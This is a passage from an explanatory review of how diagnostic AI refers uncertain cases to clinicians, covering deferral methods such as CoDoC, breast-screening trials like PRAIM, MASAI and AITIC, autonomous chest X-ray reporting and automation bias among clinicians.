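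The curve leaves out what happens to the referred cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a "combined quality" measure that also gives credit for each referred case that the AI would have got wrong. Even this measure assumes that the referral helps. Konuk and colleagues count the final errors instead:

joint risk at coverage τ = AI errors on the cases it keeps + doctors' errors on the cases it refers,

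with both as shares of all cases. At full coverage this is the AI's error rate, and at zero coverage it is the doctors'. If the confidence signal is useless, the curve between those points is a straight line. A good signal makes it dip below both ends, and the lowest point is the best share of cases to refer.

In their ovarian ultrasound data, with about 14 doctors assessing each patient, the dip did appear, but its position depended on the confidence method. The combined system did best when the AI kept 95% of cases with one method and 60% with another. Referring more cases than that made the results worse. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system scored about 4% higher than either the AI or the doctors alone on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, and it took 75% less of the doctors' time. Cases from new hospitals and machines generally had to be referred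 more often, so a threshold chosen at one site may be too lenient at another.

Readers may not have enough capacity to use the best threshold. Mastrianni and colleagues show the downside of reducing their workload by having AI rule out the lowest-scoring mammograms. They used 390 images from Emory University and an algorithm from a public competition.

| Healthy images the AI clears | AI sensitivity | Pathway sensitivity | Pathway specificity |
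|---|---|---|---|
| None (radiologist reads all) | – | 76% | 77% |
| 10% | 98% | 76% | 78% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% | 88% |
| 70% | 72% | 62% | 93% |

When disease is rare, the share of reading saved is roughly the share of healthy images the AI clears. Here, saving the first 10% of reading did not reduce sensitivity, but saving half reduced it by nearly 7 percentage points. The loss depends heavily on the AI. On Swedish mammograms, a stronger commercial product cleared half of the healthy women and lost at most 0.2 percentage points of sensitivity.

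If a programme has too few readers, it should refer the cases with the highest expected harm and report the sensitivity it gives up. Suppose the invented programme drops the 963 lowest-scoring of its 2,000 referrals, including three people with the disease. That nearly halves the reading and misses at most three more cases a year. Dropping the same number at random would leave about 24 people with the disease unreviewed.

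### Sensitivity of the whole pathway

As in the earlier example of pathway sensitivity, the AI does better on the cases it keeps than the programme does overall. The AI keeps 30 people with the disease and flags 29 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. The other 50 go to readers. If the readers find 85% of them, or 42.5 on average, then

pathway sensitivity = (29 + 42.5) / 80 = 89%.

The pathway's sensitivity depends mostly on the readers because they see five in eight of the people with the disease. They would have to find 47 of their 50 to bring it up to 95%. With improvement, the AI could find only one more person among the cases it keeps.

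The AI alone, with a single cut-off, would miss fewer people than the pathway. It finds 76 of the 80 because it flags many of the borderline cases that readers would clear, but it also raises 992 false alarms. The pathway raises only about 100 if the readers wrongly flag 5% of the healthy people referred to them. At the costs given earlier, the pathway's total is about 7,200 units, compared with 11,900 for the AI alone, but a programme that requires a sensitivity of at least 95% couldn't use the pathway.

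The cut-offs themselves were wrong for these readers, since the original calculation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. With 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the expected cost of a referral is

1 + 0.15 × 500 × p + 0.05 × 10 × (1 − p).

Comparing this with the losses from clearing and flagging gives a review band of 0.35% to 10%, instead of 0.2% to 90%. The upper cut-off falls so far because a false alarm causes only a small loss. Someone with a 50% chance of disease should go straight to the follow-up test, since a reader might wrongly send them home.

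### Learning to defer

The last calculation used the same reader error rates for every case. In practice, some cases are much harder for readers than others, and Kim and colleagues found that radiologists also struggled in the Gray Zone. Learning to defer is a method for predicting where a person will do better than the AI. Developers add the answer "defer" to the diagnoses that a neural network can give, and penalise the network during training for both wrong diagnoses and deferrals. If they have readers' answers for the training cases, they can make the penalty for a deferral depend on whether the reader was wrong. The network can then learn to diagnose a difficult case itself when readers are more likely to get it wrong.

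Developers who don't have readers' diagnoses often apply the same penalty to every deferral. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) fed the outputs of 50 networks and measures of their uncertainty into a second network that either diagnosed or deferred each patient. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this method deferred 36% of patients, while learning to defer without the uncertainty measures deferred 69% to reach the same accuracy on the patients who weren't deferred.

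The method also helped when the networks rarely disagreed. In a test on hospital records, all 50 networks agreed for 86% of patients, so a rule based on disagreement could refer at most 14%. The second network deferred 49% and was clearly more accurate on the rest. But Liu and colleagues calculated overall performance by assuming that every deferred patient would get the right diagnosis, so their results don't show what real readers would add.

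### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns when to defer to a clinician from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis in each past case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed it at Google and DeepMind for diagnostic products that a hospital can't modify, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). For a new patient, CoDoC needs only the AI's score.

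The rule works in four steps:

1. Choose the AI's cut-off and decide how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.
2. Split the past cases into four groups, by whether the person had the disease and whether the clinician flagged them, and estimate how the AI's scores are spread in each group.
3. For each possible score, calculate whether weighted accuracy would rise or fall if the clinician decided instead of the AI.
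4. Refer the cases whose scores make it rise.

When a case scores just below the cut-off, the AI's answer is negative. Referring such cases to clinicians catches the people with the disease whom they would flag, but also adds the healthy people they would flag by mistake. CoDoC smooths the estimates in the second step. With few diseased cases, many pairs of thresholds fit the past data equally well, and smoothing helps to choose a pair that also works on new patients. On large data sets, smoothing made almost no difference.

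The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months. UK programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers tuned CoDoC either to find more cancers or to recall fewer healthy women.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
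| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last arrangement is the most attractive. It found about as many cancers as double reading, lowered recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The evidence is weaker for Dvijotham and colleagues' claim that CoDoC with one reader beat double reading while using 15% of that reader's time. Its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower than double reading's, or about 13 of the 414 cancers, and counted as no worse only because the study allowed a margin of five points.

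In a test at an American hospital using a different manufacturer's AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would have changed the sensitivity by three percentage points.

The tuberculosis data were chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

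| Product | Sensitivity, AI alone | With CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

CoDoC significantly improved products 1 to 3, but required one radiologist reading for every three or four people. It did not significantly improve products 4 and 5, the two strongest. Their specificity rose, but their sensitivity fell by about a point. A slightly higher cut-off might have had much the same effect without a radiologist.

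Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two products. They allowed up to ten referral bands and trained CoDoC on the test cases, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. Even that limit was very close to how the AI performed alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for reviewers. The limit doesn't apply to rules that use other information, such as symptoms or a previous X-ray.

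*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring, and dividing the cases between them reduced radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%. Referral helps most when the AI and the readers have different strengths. However, the CoDoC results come from past decisions by readers who saw every case, and readers may judge differently when they see only the referred ones.

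### Gaps between groups of patients

Referral can raise accuracy in every group and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose the 80 people with the disease come equally from two groups. The AI alone finds 36 of 40 in group A and 34 of 40 in group B. Its four misses in group A have borderline scores, and three go to a reader, who finds the disease. In group B, five of its six misses have high-confidence scores, so only one goes to a reader, who also finds the disease. The programme now finds 39 people in group A and 35 in group B, and the gap in sensitivity has doubled from 5 to 10 percentage points.

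Mastrianni and colleagues' Swedish data show a real but smaller effect on false alarms. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours and makes mammograms harder to read. When the AI cleared half of the healthy women, specificity rose from 88.3% to 95.4% for women with the least dense breasts, but only from 89.3% to 93.6% for those with the densest. The false-alarm rate in the densest group therefore went from slightly lower than in the least dense group to higher. Sensitivity stayed at 82% in the least dense group and 52% in the densest. Rule-out can't close that gap because it never detects a cancer that the radiologist missed.

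CoDoC shows that referral can partly make up for an AI's weakness in one group of patients. In women over 70, the AI's specificity was much worse than the reader's. CoDoC had no information about age, but it referred more of these women because their scores differed from those of younger women, and this recovered much of the loss. If the AI's scores look the same in two groups but are less reliable in one, a rule that uses only the score will treat both alike.

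For each group, programmes should measure the pathway's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the share of people referred. A group referred more often gets more human attention but also waits longer for results.

### Getting the case to a reader

A case may need manual review for reasons other than a score between two cut-offs. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose three routes: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides without seeing the AI's answer, or a clinician decides with the AI's answer. The choice depends on the AI's confidence, the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the known weaknesses of the AI and clinicians. They criticise CoDoC for letting a confident AI make critical decisions alone.

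One example is an AI that reads biopsies of the large bowel. Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal. The AI could report some of the normal samples itself, while a pathologist would see every abnormal result, however confident the AI was. A check before the AI runs would remove unsuitable slides. The rules would need review after every software update.

The reviewer needs the original images, earlier examinations, the patient's history and the reason for the referral. A blurred photograph should be retaken. If an image is unlike the training data, the reviewer should read it without seeing the AI's answer. In borderline cases, whether to show the answer depends on how it affects the reviewer's judgement.

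Each referral also needs a time limit based on how quickly a delay could harm the patient. A possible brain bleed needs review within minutes, while a screening mammogram can wait for days. Readers can meet that limit only if they have spare capacity. With 250 working days a year, the invented programme refers eight people a day. If its readers can review ten a day, a two-week absence leaves a backlog of 80 cases, which takes 40 working days to clear at two extra cases a day.

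When something goes wrong, the safe default is that no case becomes negative unless the AI or a person has actually cleared it. A programme could write this into its rules as follows:

| Event | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The AI returns an error or no score | The case joins the manual queue with a note that the AI has not read it |
| The AI stops working for more than an hour | All new cases go to readers, the most urgent first, and a manager calls in extra staff |
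| Nobody opens a referral within half the time limit | The system alerts a second named reader |
| The time limit passes | The lead clinician assigns the case, and staff tell the patient that the result is late |
| The reviewer can't decide | A second reader looks at the case or the patient has another test |

Staff should also check each day that the cleared, flagged, referred and failed cases add up to the number of people examined, since a case lost between two computer systems triggers no alarm. Even a short failure uses up a lot of capacity. The invented programme examines 40 people a day, so one day without the AI leaves 30 unread cases, and the readers would need 15 working days to catch up.

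## What happens when AI decides the confident cases alone?

Most studies of breast screening suggest that AI could close the cases it is most confident about without reducing the number of cancers found, and that this would cut radiologists' reading by at least a third. The number of cancers the AI would miss is less certain, because in most of these studies a radiologist still read the cases it would have closed, and few studies followed the women long enough to count the cancers that appeared later.

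### Simulations on past mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing mammograms by the AI's confidence, an approach it called decision referral. The AI scores each examination from 0 to 1 and has two cut-offs, like the rules in the previous section. In the main version, 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above the lower cut-off, and 98% of the healthy examinations scored below the upper one.

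The researchers tested this on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone, with one cut-off | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
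| AI and radiologist, AI clears fewer | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| AI and radiologist, AI clears more and flags fewer | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but the two together did better than either alone. The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.982 on the cases where it was confident and 0.951 on all cases.

Double reading had found every cancer in the data, so the comparison doesn't show how often the AI would catch or clear cancers that both readers missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident decisions. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study.

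Vara also paid for a later simulation by Fisches with a newer version of its AI. *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* compared seven ways of using the AI on 1.66 million examinations from Germany, 223,603 from the UK and 22,779 from Sweden. Decision referral for the whole programme did best. In the German data, it raised detection from 6.32 to 6.85 cancers per 1,000 examinations, lowered recalls from 4.1% to 3.6% and cut reading by 84%. In the UK data, detection rose from 8.19 to 8.59 per 1,000 with 81% less reading. In the Swedish data, detection rose by 17.7% with 92% less reading.

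A simulation can show more cancers detected than in the original programme only if it counts some that doctors diagnosed later and assumes that an earlier work-up would have found them. Of the seven strategies, only normal triage, which is rule-out alone, showed no potential to improve detection or recall. The extra cancers come from the AI's flags, so a programme in which AI flags some cases and clears others without a doctor reading them can find more cancers overall, even if some of the cleared cases are cancers.

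The number of missed cancers depends on how many examinations the AI clears alone. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* describes a simulation on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the AI cleared scores of 1 to 5, detection fell only to 0.60% and the reading workload halved. If it cleared scores of 1 to 9, detection fell to 0.53%, a loss of about one cancer in eight.

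These studies use the AI's score as its measure of confidence. Sarah Verboom and colleagues added a separate measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious part of the breast. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the results on 41,469 examinations from Utrecht. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI's uncertainty was low enough for it to decide 38% of examinations alone, and two radiologists read the rest. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 for the examinations it decided and 0.87 for the others. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 with double reading, and recall rates were also almost the same.

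The AI cleared one cancer that the programme had found. It was an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and one of her two radiologists had also passed it as normal. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so they would benefit less from any time saved. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. AJMC reports that Verboom's team suggests limiting the AI to confident negatives and having radiologists read everything else. No woman would then be recalled without a radiologist's opinion, but the women with the most to lose from an AI error would still be those the AI cleared.

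### PRAIM: radiologists still read everything

The PRAIM study used Vara's software in routine screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 461,818 women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. For 260,739 of these women, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them, so PRAIM did not test autonomous clearance. For about 1.5% of examinations, the software had a "safety net" that showed a warning and marked the area to check again if the radiologist saw nothing suspicious.

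After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. More than half of the additional cancers found with AI were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have caused harm.

The recall result depends on the adjustment. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and some read those tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. Without adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with a placebo analysis, in which the apparent effect on detection almost disappeared, as it should if the method works.

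They also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. The increase in detection includes cancers that the safety net found, so it does not isolate the effect of autonomous clearance. The AI group's figures can be used to estimate what a programme that already has the safety net would lose by no longer reading the normal-tagged examinations. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, or one in about 7,700. They recalled 1,905 women to do so, or 95 per cancer, compared with seven per cancer across the whole AI group. Each reading took 39 seconds on average, so two readings per examination come to about 170 hours for every cancer found.

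The loss could be larger than the 20 cancers found in the AI-viewer group. Where neither radiologist used the viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI-viewer group. Chance could explain part of the difference, as could the radiologists' choice of viewer. But if the tag made radiologists in the AI-viewer group less thorough, 20 is too low. At the other group's rate, they would have found 36.

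### MASAI: one reader instead of two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. Because every examination had a human reader, MASAI did not test the AI clearing examinations on its own.

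The trial produced the best evidence on missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen.

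| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening itself found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading, as Ciurescu and colleagues report.

The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result narrowly met that limit. The true effect could still be an increase of 18%, or about 0.3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, though a decrease is more likely.

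MASAI supports removing the second reader from most examinations, but removing the only remaining reader is riskier. In the Norwegian data comparing versions of the software, the version used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. The other 13% scored lower, and under MASAI's rule their detection would depend on a single radiologist. Without that radiologist, all the patients with these cancers would receive a negative result.

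### AITIC: no reader for low-risk examinations

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, used the same software as MASAI, Transpara 1.7, but classified every examination with a score of 1 to 7 as normal without human reading. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. The trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Each woman's examination also went through ordinary double reading, so that the trial could compare the two strategies on the same women.

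| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6% and found 15% more cancers. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, well above the trial's 5% limit.

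AITIC tested autonomous clearance only hypothetically. In the other strategy, two radiologists still read the images of the 19,917 women the AI cleared. They found cancers in 11 of these women. Ten of the 11 were hard to see, in that only one of the two radiologists had noticed them.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that double reading missed. That comparison is too favourable to the company, which makes Transpara. Radiologists working with AI missed another 13 cancers in the examinations they read, so the AI strategy missed 24 of the known cancers in total. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy. ScreenPoint Medical adds that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

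As in the simulations, the extra cancers were found because AI supported the readers. AI clearance alone missed 11 cancers and avoided 39,834 readings, about 3,600 for each missed cancer. If radiologists had read every examination with AI support, they might have found up to 11 more cancers than the 228 detected, but they would have had to do nearly three times as many readings.

Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the workload reduction for each type of imaging, which lets us estimate how many examinations the AI cleared. The table compares these figures with those from PRAIM, which used ordinary mammography.

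| Examinations that AI rated normal or low risk | Number | Cancers that radiologists found | One cancer per |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, with the AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 7,700 |
| PRAIM, without the AI viewer | 107,164 | 25 | 4,300 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammography | 10,800 | 2 | 5,400 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 9,100 | 9 | 1,000 |

The two trials used different software in different populations, and two cancers are too few for a reliable rate. Still, clearance missed several times more cancers per examination in tomosynthesis than in ordinary mammography, and AI support did not clearly improve detection in tomosynthesis to offset this. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should therefore not rely on AITIC's overall result.

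The tomosynthesis results also fell short of an earlier simulation at Córdoba. AuntMinnie reports that an older version of Transpara with a similar strategy was expected to cut reading by 72% and recalls by 17%. In AITIC, reading of tomosynthesis fell by 65.5% and recalls hardly changed.

### The cancers that nobody found

A paired design such as AITIC's is good at showing which of two strategies finds more cancers, because both are tested on the same women, but it can't show how many cancers both missed. If the AI clears a mammogram with a faint tumour, the trial records a miss only if the radiologists in the other strategy see the tumour, and otherwise records the woman as healthy.

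Following the women for longer would reveal some of these cancers, but not what would have happened under each strategy alone. When either strategy finds a cancer, the woman is treated, so the cancer can't appear later as an interval cancer. Some of the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found might have become dangerous within two years, and others might never have caused symptoms. AITIC's AI strategy found 35% more carcinoma in situ but only 10% more invasive cancer, so overdiagnosis could explain part of its lead. ScreenTrustCAD, another paired trial, has the same problem. Ciurescu and colleagues report that AI alone found 98% as many cancers in that trial as two radiologists did.

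Counting cancers diagnosed after screening can greatly change measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluates Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. Measured against all the cancers diagnosed in that time, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Some of the rest may have been invisible or absent at screening.

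*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* suggests how many women with interval cancers an AI might clear. Radiologists re-examined the images of 46 such women. The AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. The other 19 apparently had low scores and would have gone unread under AITIC's rule. The radiologists judged that 19 of the 46 had shown no sign of cancer, so a human reader would not have helped every woman the AI cleared.

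Data on PRAIM's interval cancers will be available after two to three years of follow-up, but they also can't show what happens when low-risk examinations go unread, because radiologists read every examination in the study. A direct test would assign women at random, as MASAI did, and have no radiologist read the low-risk examinations in one group. It would have to be at least as large as MASAI, which needed almost 106,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

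### Keeping one person on every case

A more cautious arrangement pairs the AI with one human reader and calls in a second only when they disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this arrangement using 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's answers. The study covered age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and retinal vein occlusion, a blockage of the veins that drain the retina. Two of its four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

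The arrangement needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for ordinary double reading. The ranges in the table come from different combinations of readers.

| Disease | Sensitivity, human readers only | Sensitivity, AI with human readers | AI misses corrected | AI false alarms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 2–20 of 67 | 230–338 of 358 |
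| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 17–20 of 37 | 65–70 of 72 |
| Vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 0–1 of 2 | 490–492 of 492 |

Human readers corrected most of the AI's false alarms but far fewer of its misses. The final answer is a majority vote, so both readers must disagree with the AI to overturn it. If the first reader also misses the disease, the second never sees the photograph. Readers can easily recognize a healthy retina as normal, but photographs with disease that the AI misses are often hard for people too. This is especially true of macular degeneration, where the specialists often disagreed, with one calling 7.8% of photographs positive and another 17.4%.

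So the AI's cut-off matters even when people read every case. Baek and colleagues used cut-offs that earlier data suggested would give 99% sensitivity. In Seoul, the AI alone reached 99.4% sensitivity for vein occlusion but only about 93% for the other two diseases, another example of a cut-off failing to keep its expected sensitivity in a new setting.

The researchers then compared target sensitivities of 95% and 99.5%. For macular degeneration, the higher target raised overall sensitivity from 85.4% to 94.0% with one pair of readers, and from 92.1% to 97.3% with another. Specificity fell from about 99% to 97%, and human readings rose from at most 1.07 per photograph to at most 1.17. Sensitivity rose by 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points for diabetic retinopathy, and by less than one point for vein occlusion, where the AI already missed almost no cases. A small increase in second readings thus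 produced a large increase in sensitivity where the AI had been weakest.

The figures probably favour the human readers, because the reference standard was based on the same three specialists' labels. The study also left out photographs that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify, and these borderline cases are the most likely to cause disagreement in practice.

### Normal chest X-rays

To clear a chest X-ray, an AI has to rule out every important abnormality, rather than one disease as in a screening mammogram. Many hospital patients also have something wrong. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* reports a test on 1,529 patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. The AI recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and all but one of the 617 critical ones. In their original reports, radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

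The AI was so cautious that it would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays, normal and abnormal. It would also have cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared would have been abnormal. With the same sensitivity, that share would be much smaller in a population with fewer abnormal X-rays.

Later research suggests that AI could decide more cases alone. A study led by Plesner concluded that AI could report more than half of the normal chest X-rays in a hospital population, or over 20% of all chest X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current reports contain. The study was retrospective, and Plesner told RSNA that the method needs a prospective test before wide use.

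UK researchers compared ChestLink, software that reports only X-rays it is highly confident are normal, with 82,761 reports by clinicians, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Routine reports make a large study affordable but are a weak reference standard. If they miss as many abnormalities as the reports in the 1,529-patient study did, an AI will seem accurate when it repeats the clinicians' mistakes and wrong when it finds what they missed.

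*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at several centres in shadow mode, where the AI reads live cases but its output doesn't affect care. Such a trial can reveal problems that tests on stored images miss. When Google's mammography AI ran this way on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites, its scores had shifted from those in the earlier data, so the cut-off needed recalibrating. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, an expert named Gefter argues that autonomous reading needs continuous, real-time detection of such drift, and that no sufficiently reliable method exists yet.

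## How well do clinicians judge the cases referred to them?

Clinicians often judge a referred case differently than they would without AI, and they can miss more disease or find more. In an experiment with 259 hospital clinicians, those who saw that an AI had withheld its opinion left more sick patients untreated than clinicians did without AI. In breast screening, radiologists find more cancers when they read a list that contains more of them, but they also raise more false alarms.

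Most simulations leave out these effects. They combine the AI's output with readers' past decisions, so they assume that clinicians judge referred cases as if no AI existed. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* is one such simulation, on 275,900 mammograms. If the AI disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the original arbitration decision by one or more radiologists. If there had been no arbitration, they used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases matched the first reader's. The simulation therefore always overruled the AI in these cases, although a real arbitrator who saw the AI's mark on the image might have agreed with it.

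### What clinicians did when the AI withheld its answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 45 cases based on real patients who had acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each condition has its own treatment, so a clinician makes three decisions per patient.

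Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 of the 135 scores, nearly all of them wrong. They still saw the scores for the patient's other conditions. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that a deferral was not a sign for or against the condition.

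The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was one of those 28.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: false-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false-negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
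| Diagnosis: false-positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the AI's incorrect scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant change. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not significant. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely, but missed diagnoses rose by seven percentage points and false positives fell by seven. Neither change was significant, but both fit the idea that clinicians are less willing to diagnose a condition when the AI gives no score for it.

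If the referral message had an effect of this size in the invented programme, it would lower the readers' sensitivity from 85% to 74% and pathway sensitivity from 89% to 82.5%.

The AI still helped overall. On the other 107 scores, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group with withheld scores. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the wrong ones withheld. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the additional missed treatments.

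Most of the increase in misses came from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice. Their false-negative rate for treatment rose from 30% to 43%, while the rate among the 78 who had used one rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Medical training probably does not fully explain the difference, because the rate rose by 11 percentage points among all physicians.

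Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the misses. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see, because those conditions came to mind more easily.

The online cases put no patient at risk, and clinicians might be more careful on a ward. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change from that baseline, though not the differences between the two AI groups. The referral mechanism was also unrealistically good, because the researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses. A system using the confidence signals described earlier would withhold many more correct answers and still show some wrong ones.

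### A simpler task in which the message helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that telling people an AI had referred a photograph to them made them more accurate. They asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. An AI had referred all 80, and its answer was right for half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when they also saw a message saying that the AI had referred it. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people concentrate harder.

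The wildlife task had only one question per photograph, so a withheld answer left no other AI output to distract people. That may explain why the results differ, but the participants and stakes also differed. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their result to hold for other data sets or levels of expertise.

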